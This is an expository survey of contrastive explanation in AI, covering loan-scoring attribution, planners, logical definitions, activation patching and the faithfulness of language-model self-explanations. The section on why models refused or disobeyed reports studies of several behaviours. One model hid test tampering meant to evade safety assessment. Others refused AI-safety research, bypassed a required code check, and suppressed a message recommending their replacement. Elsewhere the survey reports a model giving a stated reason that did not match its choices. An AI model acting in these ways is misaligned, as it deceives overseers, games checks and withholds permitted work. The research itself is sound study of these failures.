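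A developer who runs several of these tools on the same refusal may find that one attributes it to the applicant's time in her job, another to her debt and a third to her income. All three answers can be right because they address different questions. Her time in the job explains most of the gap between her and the average applicant, her debt explains the gap between her and her neighbour, and her lower income explains why the bank approved her last year but not this year. Stating the foil with each answer removes the apparent conflict.

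Two tools can also give different answers to the same question without either being wrong, as with the three counterfactual explanations. "A debt of £4,000 would have been enough" and "six years in the job would have been enough" can both be true. Both are also consistent with a Shapley value, which measures how much of a gap an input accounts for rather than the smallest change that would lead to an approval.

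If two tools measure the same quantity for the same program, with the same reference, and give different numbers, at least one is wrong. An example would be if both compared her score with the average applicant's, but one attributed −2 to debt and the other −8. This can easily happen with large programs. A program with 30 inputs has far too many orderings of those inputs to try them all, so tools use a sample. Some tools also analyse a simplified imitation of the program, which may be inaccurate for this applicant. An engineer can check a counterfactual explanation by running the bank's own program on the changed inputs, which would immediately disprove a claim that £50,000 would have been enough.

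Rerunning the program will not catch every bad answer, though. Suppose the applicant asks why the bank approved her neighbour and not her, and the bank replies that she has been in her job for only two years. Rerunning the program with six years shows that she would have been approved. But the neighbour has also been in his job for two years, so the reply does not explain the difference. Citing Monash's invitation to Lewis fails in the same way, because Oxford had invited him too. Someone has to compare the answer with the question to find this mistake.

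### Forcing the user's alternative on a planner

People who question a plan often have another one in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) let the user state part of that alternative by asking, for example, why the plan includes an action, why it leaves one out, or why one action comes before another. The program adds this foil to the original problem as an extra requirement and runs the same planner again. It then shows the two plans side by side, with the differences in colour.

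In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move one pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must prepare a shelf before either robot can store a pallet there, it can't do so while carrying a pallet, and only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. In the original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.003 units of time. Tom passes shelf 6 early on, so a user may ask why it doesn't pick up the pallet there. The program adds the requirement that Tom load that pallet at some point, and the new plan takes 23.502 units.

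Comparing the plans shows what causes the delay. Tom has to prepare shelf 1 before he can deliver anything to it, so he goes there first and then comes back to shelf 6. Jerry, who is bringing the other pallet to shelf 6, waits at the next shelf for 11 time units until Tom has left. But the program only displays the differences between the plans, so the user has to work out which difference caused the delay.

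A foil that covers only one action also leaves the planner a lot of freedom. When a user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, the planner produces a plan of 23.004 units in which he prepares it but nobody uses it. When Krarup and colleagues required the action to contribute to a goal, the planner produced a plan of 29.003 units in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4, picks it up again and carries on. This meets the requirement but is surely not what the user had in mind. Krarup and colleagues expect users to refine their questions over several rounds, which would be necessary here.

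Krarup and colleagues also asked 15 people to watch plans being carried out and ask questions about them. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive. This is weaker evidence that people ask contrastive questions than it seems, because in the largest group, of 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used". Anyone can attach that foil to any why-question, and Ruben would have called it a pleonasm. The 35 questions about why the plan used one action rather than another are better evidence.

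Rerunning the planner with the user's suggestion can justify the original plan without explaining why the planner chose it. Miller's survey distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached a decision from a justification, which shows that the decision was a good one. The plan with Tom's help is 3.499 units longer, which justifies rejecting his help. That difference explains the original choice only if the planner would have chosen the alternative had it been quicker. Many planners stop at the first workable plan or when time runs out, so they may never have evaluated the alternative. Sometimes the user's suggestion leads to a better plan, and then the answer to "why not this?" is that the planner did not find it.

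### Broken rules and unfinished searches

A planner can give more of a reason if its designers specify what it should avoid. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built a program that schedules hospital nurses and adds penalty points whenever a schedule breaks a rule. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds three points, and leaving a shift short of staff adds more than five. If a user asks why Zelda has 3 February off, the program forbids that day off, makes a new schedule and checks which new penalties appear. It reports that the new schedule would break the rule that Zelda's days off should start on a Saturday. The user gets a second schedule and a cause of the difference between the two.

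The program's answer about another nurse, Howard, contains a mistake. Howard has no preferences, and the user asks why he is not on the day shift on 8 February. The program puts him on that shift and searches for the best schedule, but there are so many possible schedules that Merhout and Inclezan stop the search if it stalls for five seconds. The last schedule it found puts Yanni on the night shift against her wishes. The program then reports that "all possible schedules would violate policies", with a note that other schedules may violate different ones. An unfinished search can't show that every schedule violates a policy. There may be a schedule that puts Howard on the day shift and breaks no rules, in which case Yanni's preference does not explain why he isn't on that shift. The program should have reported only that it had found no better schedule in the time available.

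The problem is worse for planners that deal with continuous quantities, such as a car's speed or the water level in a tank. No general method can always determine whether such a problem has a solution. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) explains that when a planner fails to find a plan that includes the user's suggestion, the reason may be that none exists or that the planner could not find it. Sarwar adds a separate check that tries to prove, within set limits, that no plan exists. The system would need such a proof to justify telling the user that the suggestion is impossible.

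These systems all require the user to state the foil, but *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also covers questions that leave it out. BDI agents are programs whose designers represent their information as beliefs and their aims as desires and intentions. In one example, an agent on its way to get coffee fetches its own card rather than somebody else's. The explanation is that its own card was available and that its settings rank using its own card above using another person's. The explanation leaves out everything the two options have in common.

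If the user asks only "why did you get your own card?", the program finds every option the agent could have taken at that point, works out the answer for each and combines them. This avoids having to guess the foil. The combined answer gets longer with every option, but the method works because a BDI agent has only a few options at each step. For the loan applicant, a combined answer would have to cover her neighbour, her brother, last year and the other bank, and she would again have to look for the part she wanted.

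### Logical definitions and what they cost

Lipton never found a general rule for what counts as a counterpart, and a computer can't rely on human intuition to recognize one. Several groups of logicians have since tried to define counterparts for systems that reason from explicit rules.

Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, consider a system that selects candidates for interview. It selects qualified people who have published in a journal, and it counts anyone who leads a research group or has funding as qualified. Alice has a journal article, leads a group and has funding. Bob has only a conference paper. A program that explains the two results separately may report that Alice got an interview because she has a journal article and leads a group, and that Bob would have got one if his paper had been in a journal and he had funding. Both explanations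 are true, but they use different facts about qualification, leading a group for Alice and funding for Bob. Miller had complained of this fault. A contrastive explanation that compares both people on the same points is that Alice's paper is in a journal and Bob's is not, and only Alice has funding.

To find such matches, Koopmann and colleagues use patterns with gaps for names, such as "x has funding from z". A fact about Alice and a missing fact about Bob are counterparts if they fill in the same pattern. Lipton lacked such a rule, but it still depends on how the system describes people. Suppose that professors are qualified, and that qualified people with a nomination get a job offer. The records list Alice as a professor with a nomination and Bob only as qualified. If the program uses only the records, it will report that Alice is a professor with a nomination and Bob is not. If it may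 also draw conclusions from the rules, it can report that both are qualified and only Alice has a nomination. The second report is better because Bob didn't need to be a professor to get an offer. Lipton had the same difficulty with Smith's syphilis and Jones's influenza.

A question can still have several answers. Koopmann and colleagues consider preferring explanations with the smallest difference, the most common ground or the fewest conflicts with known facts, and these preferences can lead to different explanations. In the interview example, we can imagine that Bob has funding, which conflicts with no known fact. Imagining instead that he leads Alice's group gives him more in common with her, but it conflicts with the fact that he is a postdoc, because the rules do not allow postdocs to lead groups.

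Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, give a definition for any system whose decisions can be written as logical formulas. An explanation of why one case got one result and a second case got another has three parts: a statement θ that is true of the first case, a statement θ′ that is true of the second, and a shared context χ that is true of both. They must satisfy

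θ and χ together guarantee the first result

θ′ and χ together guarantee the second result

The three statements must be as short as possible in total, with ties broken in favour of the longest shared context. For the applicant and her neighbour, θ could be "owes more than £4,000", θ′ "owes £4,000 or less", and χ "earns £40,000 and has been in the job for two years". The context is part of the explanation because a debt of more than £4,000 would not have stopped the bank from approving somebody with a much higher income. Geibinger and colleagues also define a version for counterfactual questions, where there is no neighbour and the program has to construct the second case.

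Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, add contrasts that keep the person and change the category. Besides asking why a company hired Alice and not Bob, a user can ask why the system classes Bob as a theorist rather than an AI expert. Their explanations can cite general rules as well as facts about individuals. They start from an explanation of the fact and fit the foil to it, whereas Koopmann and colleagues look for the smallest difference overall. Mahmood and colleagues expect that search to need much more computing.

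Computation time is a serious obstacle to all such definitions. Geibinger and colleagues prove that their main problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in the better-known class NP can be hard to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check. For Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems, even checking seems to be hard, because an explanation has to guarantee the result in every case that fits its description. Three yes-or-no features give only eight cases, but 50 give more than a thousand trillion. In the system that Koopmann and colleagues use, computation time depends on what counts as the best explanation. For a simple rule language, a computer can quickly check one form of the smallest-difference requirement, but checking that an explanation has the fewest conflicts can take exponential time if the explanation may mention people or things that are not in the records.

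These results concern the worst case, and both groups have programs that run on real examples. But the results qualify Miller's claim that contrastive questions are easier to answer than plain ones. A contrastive answer is shorter and easier to take in, but finding the shortest one may require a great deal of computing. Krarup and colleagues avoided this by not asking for the smallest difference between two plans, and found that adding the user's foil did not slow their planner significantly on average. For a bank whose model has three inputs, the computing required is negligible. With hundreds of inputs, the bank may have to settle for an explanation that is correct and fairly short, without knowing whether a shorter one exists.

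## Contrast in explaining language models

A bank's program can only approve or refuse, so a question about one of its decisions usually has an obvious foil. A language model has far more possible outputs. At each step it gives a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and pieces of words. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Someone who asks why the model wrote a particular word could be comparing it with any of the others.

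*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary feature attribution usually gives most of the credit to the last word of the prompt, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" or "walking" would have followed it just as well. The choice of a word depends on grammar, tense and meaning at once, and a single set of scores mixes the evidence for all of them.

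### Scoring the prompt against a foil

Contrastive attribution scores each word of the prompt by its effect on the difference between the chosen word and a named foil. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, developed a version for programs that classify texts. They altered the program's internal representation of a text so that only the features separating two labels remained. Yin and Neubig extended the idea to language models by adapting three existing methods. The simplest erases one word of the prompt at a time:

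score = (logit of chosen word − logit of foil, with the full prompt) − (the same difference, with the word erased)

The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Yin and Neubig report for GPT-2.

| Erased word | Fall in "barking" | Fall in "crying" | Fall in "walking" | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
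| stop | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Erasing "stop" lowers the logit of "barking" by 2 and raises that of "walking" by 1, so the score of "stop" for "barking" rather than "walking" is 2 − (−1) = 3. The model wrote "barking" rather than "walking" because of the word "stop", and rather than "crying" because of the word "dog". Without a foil such as "walking" or "crying", "from" would have had the highest score.

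The method uses a single prompt, with no second case for comparison, so it is closer to Lewis's model than to Lipton's difference condition. The word "from" explains neither contrast, just as Lewis's wish to be near friends did not explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford. But the method avoids Lewis's difficulty with two invitations. If one word favours "barking" and another favours "crying" just as strongly, they get equal and opposite scores, so a reader can see that they cancel out.

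A model's word can have tens of thousands of foils, but an explanation that works for one foil will often work for a whole group of them. Yin and Neubig tried 10,000 foils for each of a set of common words and grouped the foils that the same parts of the prompt ruled out. When the model's word was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "hers" fell into one group.

To check the scores, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", in which an earlier word determines which version is grammatical. Contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than plain scores did, and some plain methods did no better than random numbers. The test assumes that the model relies on that word too, which it may not.

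### What later tests changed

Contrast seems to matter less when there are few possible outputs. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, a 2023 study of text classification, compared explanations with the words that people had marked as important. On a set of biographies sorted into five occupations, contrastive explanations matched those words no better than plain ones did. When there are only two labels, a plain explanation already has an implied foil.

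Simple subtraction can also fail to produce a contrast. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) examines programs that translate English speech into languages where some adjectives show the speaker's gender, such as "curiosa" for a woman and "curioso" for a man. Scores based on the difference between the two forms' probabilities closely matched scores that ignored the foil, with a correlation of 0.93 for French. Scores that measured one form relative to the other had a correlation of only 0.33 with those that ignored the foil. A likely reason is that the chosen form can be much more probable than the foil, for example 90% against 1%. Hiding part of the recording then usually changes the larger probability much more, so subtracting the smaller one makes little difference. Logits are less prone to this, because the difference between two logits depends only on the ratio of the probabilities.

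*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) tested contrastive scores of this kind by hiding the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of the recording. This changed the model's choice of gender in 37% to 47% of examples. In the rest, the test did not confirm that the hidden parts had determined the choice.

On harder tasks, a foil may be difficult to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes that small open models made in following instructions, mathematics, coding and using software tools. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and an alternative token that would have corrected the answer. They found a usable pair in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the task, mainly because no single token would have corrected the rest, so the useful foil for a long answer is often a different plan.

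When there was a usable pair, the scores were often informative. One user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model, wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". Tan and colleagues used "and" as the foil. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it clearly did so only in the larger Qwen3-4B. In 60 failures from all four kinds of task, hiding an average of 1.7 high-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model preferring the wrong token. Mathematical errors were harder to explain. Qwen3-0.6B calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1, and the scores did not show why.

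Tan and colleagues also tried three other foils for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. The tokens varied much less than in the "barking" example, probably because all the foils corrected the same mistake.

Researchers also need to keep the foil fixed during an experiment. If the foil is defined as the runner-up token, a change to the model may produce a new runner-up, and researchers will then be answering different questions before and after the change. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) avoids this by fixing both the foil and the token it is compared with before changing the model.

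### Activation patching and the second prompt

Activation patching shows which parts of a model produce an output. An activation is a value, or set of values, that the model calculates on the way from the prompt to the output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". With this pair, the procedure is as follows:

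1. Run the model on the Paris prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Rome prompt, and subtract the logit of "Italy" from the logit of "France".
3. Run the Rome prompt again, but replace one activation with the value saved from the Paris run. Let the model calculate everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure how far the difference between "France" and "Italy" has moved towards its value in the Paris run.

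*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) expresses the result as a share:

share restored = (difference after copying − difference for Rome) / (difference for Paris − difference for Rome)

If the difference is 4 for Paris, −4 for Rome and 2 after copying, the activation has restored 6/8, or 75%, of the effect.

Activation patching gives no credit to an activation that has the same value in both runs, because copying it changes nothing. The method therefore builds in Lipton's difference condition, with the second prompt in the role of Jones. The second prompt also serves much the same purpose as the reference in a Shapley value. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the second prompt "essentially defines the task" and uses two kinds, one with a different letter for the correct option and one with different content.

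In a simplified example, the first prompt asks for the capital of France and offers "A: Paris" and "B: Rome", and the model answers A. Suppose one component computes which city is correct and another tracks which letter goes with which city. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies each component's value from this run into the run on a second prompt.

| Second prompt | Answer before copying | After copying the correct city | After copying the letters |
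|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France, with "A: Rome" and "B: Paris" | B | B | A |
| Capital of Italy, with "A: Paris" and "B: Rome" | B | A | B |

Both experiments are meant to explain why the model answered A rather than B, but they identify different components. When only the letters change, the correct city is Paris in both runs, so copying it has no effect. When only the country changes, the letters are the same in both runs, so copying them has no effect. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could wrongly conclude that the other component plays no part. The question therefore needs to specify the second prompt as well as the two possible answers, because the second prompt determines what counts as background.

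Researchers can use contrast to isolate the component they want to study. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) looks for components that help a model give opposites. Its first prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then asks for the partner of "clean". The second pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", and also ends with "clean". Components that only read the word "clean" should get little credit, because both prompts contain it.

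The direction of copying also matters. *reward-lens* (2026) explains that copying values from the second run into the first tests whether a component is necessary, while copying from the first into the second tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ when two components can each do a job alone, because disabling either one changes nothing but restoring either one is enough. Hart and Honoré had the same problem with the two hunters who shoot at the same moment. A researcher without a second prompt can set an activation to zero, but this may put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce.

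### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how the words of a prompt affect the output through the model's layers. Tan and colleagues start from the difference between the logits of the wrong token and the right one, and trace it backwards. Their graphs therefore show why the model wrote one token rather than the other, and leave out computation that supports both equally.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request word for word and then suggest two names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First", the next word of the user's instructions, instead of opening the brackets. The scores for the prompt did not make clear why. In the graph, support for the two tokens grew at a similar rate in the early layers, and at layer 16 support for the brackets jumped from 6.72 to 14.0. But support for "First" grew more after layer 16 and ended higher.

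The graph leaves out whatever made both tokens more likely than, say, a French word, so it doesn't explain why the model wrote "First" rather than a French word. Between each pair of layers, Tan and colleagues also keep only the strongest links, which together carry 85% of the total effect. The weaker links they omit also affect the contrast, so many small influences could add up to something the graph does not show.

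### Why a model refused or disobeyed

Most users care less about why a model chose a single word than about its behavior, such as why it refused a request or ignored an instruction. Compliance is an obvious foil, but many features of the situation could have made the difference. Researchers can change these features one at a time and see whether the model behaves differently.

In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson did this with Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5. Its task was to make a company's email to investors as persuasive as possible. One of the company's files showed that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, was using the product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email instead of simply improving it. The model might have objected to the surveillance, believed that the law required disclosure, or wanted to protect the investors.

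| Change to the prompt | Foil: no warning in the same task, but where… | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% |
| Mundane content replaces the surveillance | the file contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| The product tracks vehicles, not people | there is much less of an ethical problem | 35% |
| The file rules out any risk to investors | investors have nothing to lose | 54% |
| The file describes the business as lawful | there is no legal problem | 56% |
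| No mention of an automated workflow | humans may be checking the work | 51% |
| The client is in Sweden | the country is less notorious | 59% |
| The email goes to landlords | the reader is not deciding whether to invest | 11% |

The fall to 0% shows that the worrying content triggered the warnings, but not what the model was responding to. Of the changes to the company's circumstances, removing the ethical problem had by far the largest effect, so ethics is the best single explanation for why the model gave a warning rather than staying silent. But the surveillance was the same whether the reader was an investor or a landlord, so ethics cannot explain why the model warned investors more often. The reader's financial stake explains that better. The warning rate was 88% when the email went to the company's board, but 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator. Aditya and Gerson reasonably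 conclude that a purely ethical motive would have produced more even results, though ethics could still be the main reason the model warned investors.

Changing one feature at a time can also hide a cause. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference by itself, but it reduced the warning rate from 19% to 3% after the researchers had removed several other reasons for a warning, including signs that the email was misleading. When those other reasons were present, they were enough to produce most of the warnings regardless of the country.

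It can also be hard to tell what a change has altered. When the product tracked vehicles instead of people, the model still gave ethical reasons in 26% of runs, down from 84%, so the remaining warnings may also have been partly ethical.

In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 found a note about a test it was taking. The note's author had made the test too easy, so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the author was supposedly an earlier copy of R1, and in 7.4% when the author was supposedly an employee. An objection to weapons could explain why R1 hid the tampering at all, but not this difference, because the purpose of the tampering was the same in both cases. Aditya and Gerson attribute the difference to a tendency to stay consistent with what R1 took to be its own earlier behaviour.

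Refusals can mislead in a similar way. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes ten cases of worrying behavior for which closer study suggested a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude models refused to help with research on reducing self-preservation in AI systems, which looked like self-interest. Anthropic investigated similar refusals and found that the model may have taken the requests as attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by keeping the research topic the same and changing whatever makes the request look like a trick.

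The same article discusses a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking ignored an instruction. The model had to add an automatic check to some software, but existing errors in the code blocked its work. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, which suggests that it was avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood the instruction, the number of errors should have made little difference. It also never recommended leaving the errors alone when the researchers asked what somebody else should do in that situation.

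Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, applied the method on a much larger scale. They tested 23 models in 11 settings where a model could act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended replacing it. Across 628,653 runs, they independently varied 12 features of the situation. Six were strategic features, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and those of its users, which affected what it could gain by misbehaving. The other six included the wording of instructions and the amount of irrelevant material. The two groups explained the behaviour about equally well. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not simply pursuing results. However, Järviniemi and colleagues admit that they made this feature less prominent than the threats.

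Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves, then removing the threat to the model to test whether the threat matters. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because almost any change to a tuned scenario makes it less likely to produce misbehaviour. They therefore tuned their scenarios on random combinations of the 12 features.

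### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model why it did something is the easiest way to get an explanation, but the reply is more generated text and can sound plausible without reflecting what influenced the original answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects those influences. Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so researchers test whether its explanation helps predict what it will do when the input changes.

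Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. The researchers then chose a similar patient, who usually differed in only one or two respects, such as age. Other models predicted what the first model would say about this patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The researchers measured how many of the avoidable mistakes the explanation removed:

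gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations of their own answers were also more useful than explanations of the same answers by models from other families, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5. The advantage was small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on which family was explaining itself, but it suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

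Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Predictions can fail even when the explanation is good, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 78%. The gain with the model's explanations was 36%, so random variation accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

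*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about a wider range of behaviour. An automated system found odd behaviour in transcripts, edited the prompts and recorded which edits made a difference. For example, one model made a coding error because of misleading names in the code, so changing the names should have prevented it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict the effects of such edits. Tools that read the other model's activations did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

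Training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both also became much better at judging whether they would have answered differently without a hint, although their training included no examples with hints. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) has a similar aim and rewards models for written reasoning that predicts their answers to altered questions.

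### Unfaithful, or true of another question?

An explanation can fail a faithfulness test and still be true. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a common test in which researchers insert a word into a model's input. If the model's answer changes and its explanation doesn't mention the word, they count the explanation as unfaithful. Their foil is the answer the model gave without the word. But the model has seen only the new input, and may explain why its answer is better than the other options. It then leaves out a cause, as people do when they explain a fire without mentioning oxygen.

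The same doubt applies to a medical example in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). A Claude model's explanations often left out the patient's living conditions and medical history, which had the largest measured effects on its answer. They always mentioned the physical examination, which had very little effect. This is good evidence that the explanations did not identify what most influenced the answer. But the examination might still explain why the model rejected some other diagnosis, and testing that would require a different comparison.

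Aditya and Gerson's results show how much the question can matter. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the investors' email, it mentioned protecting investors in every run and ethics in only 84%, although ethics had the larger measured effect. This looks unfaithful if the question is why it gave a warning rather than none. But protecting investors is a good answer to why it warned investors rather than landlords, and the model was explaining an email to investors. When the researchers later asked what about emailing an investor in particular had made it want to disclose the problem, it chose protecting the recipient over holding the company to account in all 70 runs. When they asked it to rank its motives in general, it most often put human rights first. Both answers fit the experiments, though a model could also produce them by choosing what sounds reasonable.

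GPT-5.2's answer about the car is harder to defend. The foil was swerving in both versions, and a principle against taking active measures would have meant continuing in both. So unless the model's choices were random, that principle did not determine them. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating the foil when they ask for the reason, especially since models often infer the wrong one. They can then change the factor given as the reason. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) applies this to choices between candidates. If a model's stated reason for rejecting someone is a missing qualification, the researcher adds the qualification and asks again. If the model now chooses that person, the qualification made a difference. If it still rejects them, the stated reason may have been false,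 or the person may also have lacked something else. The researcher can then add the qualification to otherwise similar candidates who came closer to being chosen. If this never changes the outcome, the reason was probably unfaithful.

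## Experiments on whether contrastive explanations help users

Even a faithful explanation may be useless to the person who reads it. Contrastive explanations should help, since they are short and address what the asker wants to know. An early paper, *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009), reported that both "why" and "why not" explanations made such systems easier to understand. "Why not" explanations are contrastive because the question names a foil, something the system did not do. Later results are more mixed, partly because researchers have measured different kinds of help.

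### Six kinds of help

Suppose a loan officer sees a program's advice on each application and then makes the decision herself. An explanation of the advice could help her in several ways.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Preference | She chooses between two explanations. |
| Felt understanding | She rates how well she understands the program. |
| Trust | She rates how far she would rely on it. |
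| Prediction | She guesses what the program will advise in a new case. |
| Quality of decisions | Researchers count her correct decisions while she has the program's advice. |
| Retained skill | They count her correct decisions after taking the program away. |

Only the last three test what she can do. A gain on one outcome need not bring a gain on another. If she is right about 70% of applications on her own and the program is right about 80%, an explanation that merely persuades her to follow it every time will improve her decisions. If the program is right only 60% of the time, the same trust will make her decisions worse. In both cases, she will not have learned to spot the program's mistakes or to judge applications better herself.

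In experiments, explanations that increase people's trust in a system do not always help them predict what it will do, and vice versa. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes one study in which counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions of the system. In another study, by Wang and Yin, counterfactual explanations improved predictions but did not reliably raise confidence or trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that people trusted an optimization program more when it gave explanations, whether as rules, pictures or text, but did not consistently rate it as more understandable or predictable.

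Explanations can also raise users' confidence much more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict a language model's answers. For example, participants might see the model's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer about a sports car. When they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The explanations were not contrastive. Language models given a similar task gained far more from the explanations, 15 to 32 percentage points on average. The two tests did not use exactly the same material, but the difference is a reason for caution about studies such as Mayne and colleagues', in which models made the predictions.

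People may also feel that they understand an explanation that contains an unproven claim. Merhout and Inclezan showed 12 people their program's explanation of why the nurse Howard was not on the day shift. According to the explanation, every alternative schedule would break a rule, but the program had stopped searching before it could establish this. Ten of the 12 rated their understanding at 4 or 5 out of 5, and nobody answered that the explanation made no sense, though five wanted more information. The questions didn't prompt them to check the claim, so the survey shows that the explanation was readable but not that it helped anyone judge the schedule.

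### Pancakes and rescue drones

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, by Michael Winikoff, compares contrastive explanations with full ones and with none. It represents an agent's options as a tree. In the coffee example, the goal of getting coffee branches into using the kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop, and the kitchen branch splits into using the agent's own staff card or somebody else's. A full explanation of why the agent fetched its own card lists the goals above that action in the tree, the conditions that allowed it or ruled out other options, and the agent's preferences among the remaining options. This gives six items, including that the colleague, Ann, was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

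When the user names somebody else's card as the foil, the program finds the point in the tree where the two options diverge and drops items that lie only above it, leaving two of the six. Winikoff also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten items, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length regardless of the full one's length.

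For the experiment with people, Winikoff collected 161 responses and analysed 104 of them. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping a search-and-rescue team, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and the third saw none, with about 35 of the analysed responses in each group. At the end, everybody saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

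| What the system did | Reason in the contrastive explanation | Preferred explanation | Belief that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | They were all in the house | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
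| Flew towards a charging station | It was not there yet | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It had reached the rescuer with supplies still to deliver | No clear preference | No significant difference |
| Flew to the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | Opinions split | No significant difference |

Winikoff suggests that people disliked the contrastive explanation of why the robot used the spatula because it had an unlikely foil. The program compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake, so it left out the fact that the first side was cooked. A reader wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have needed that fact.

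The charging station seems an even clearer case. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low. Most readers would presumably want to know why it flew to the charging station rather than to the rescuer. The program instead explained why it flew to the station rather than charging at once, so its explanation never mentioned the low battery. People preferred the full explanation, which did mention the battery.

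Participants who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who saw full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full explanations. The groups did not rate the explanations' quality or level of detail significantly differently. Participants felt they understood better with contrastive explanations in only one of six scenarios. If there were no real differences, six tests would produce at least one such difference about a quarter of the time.

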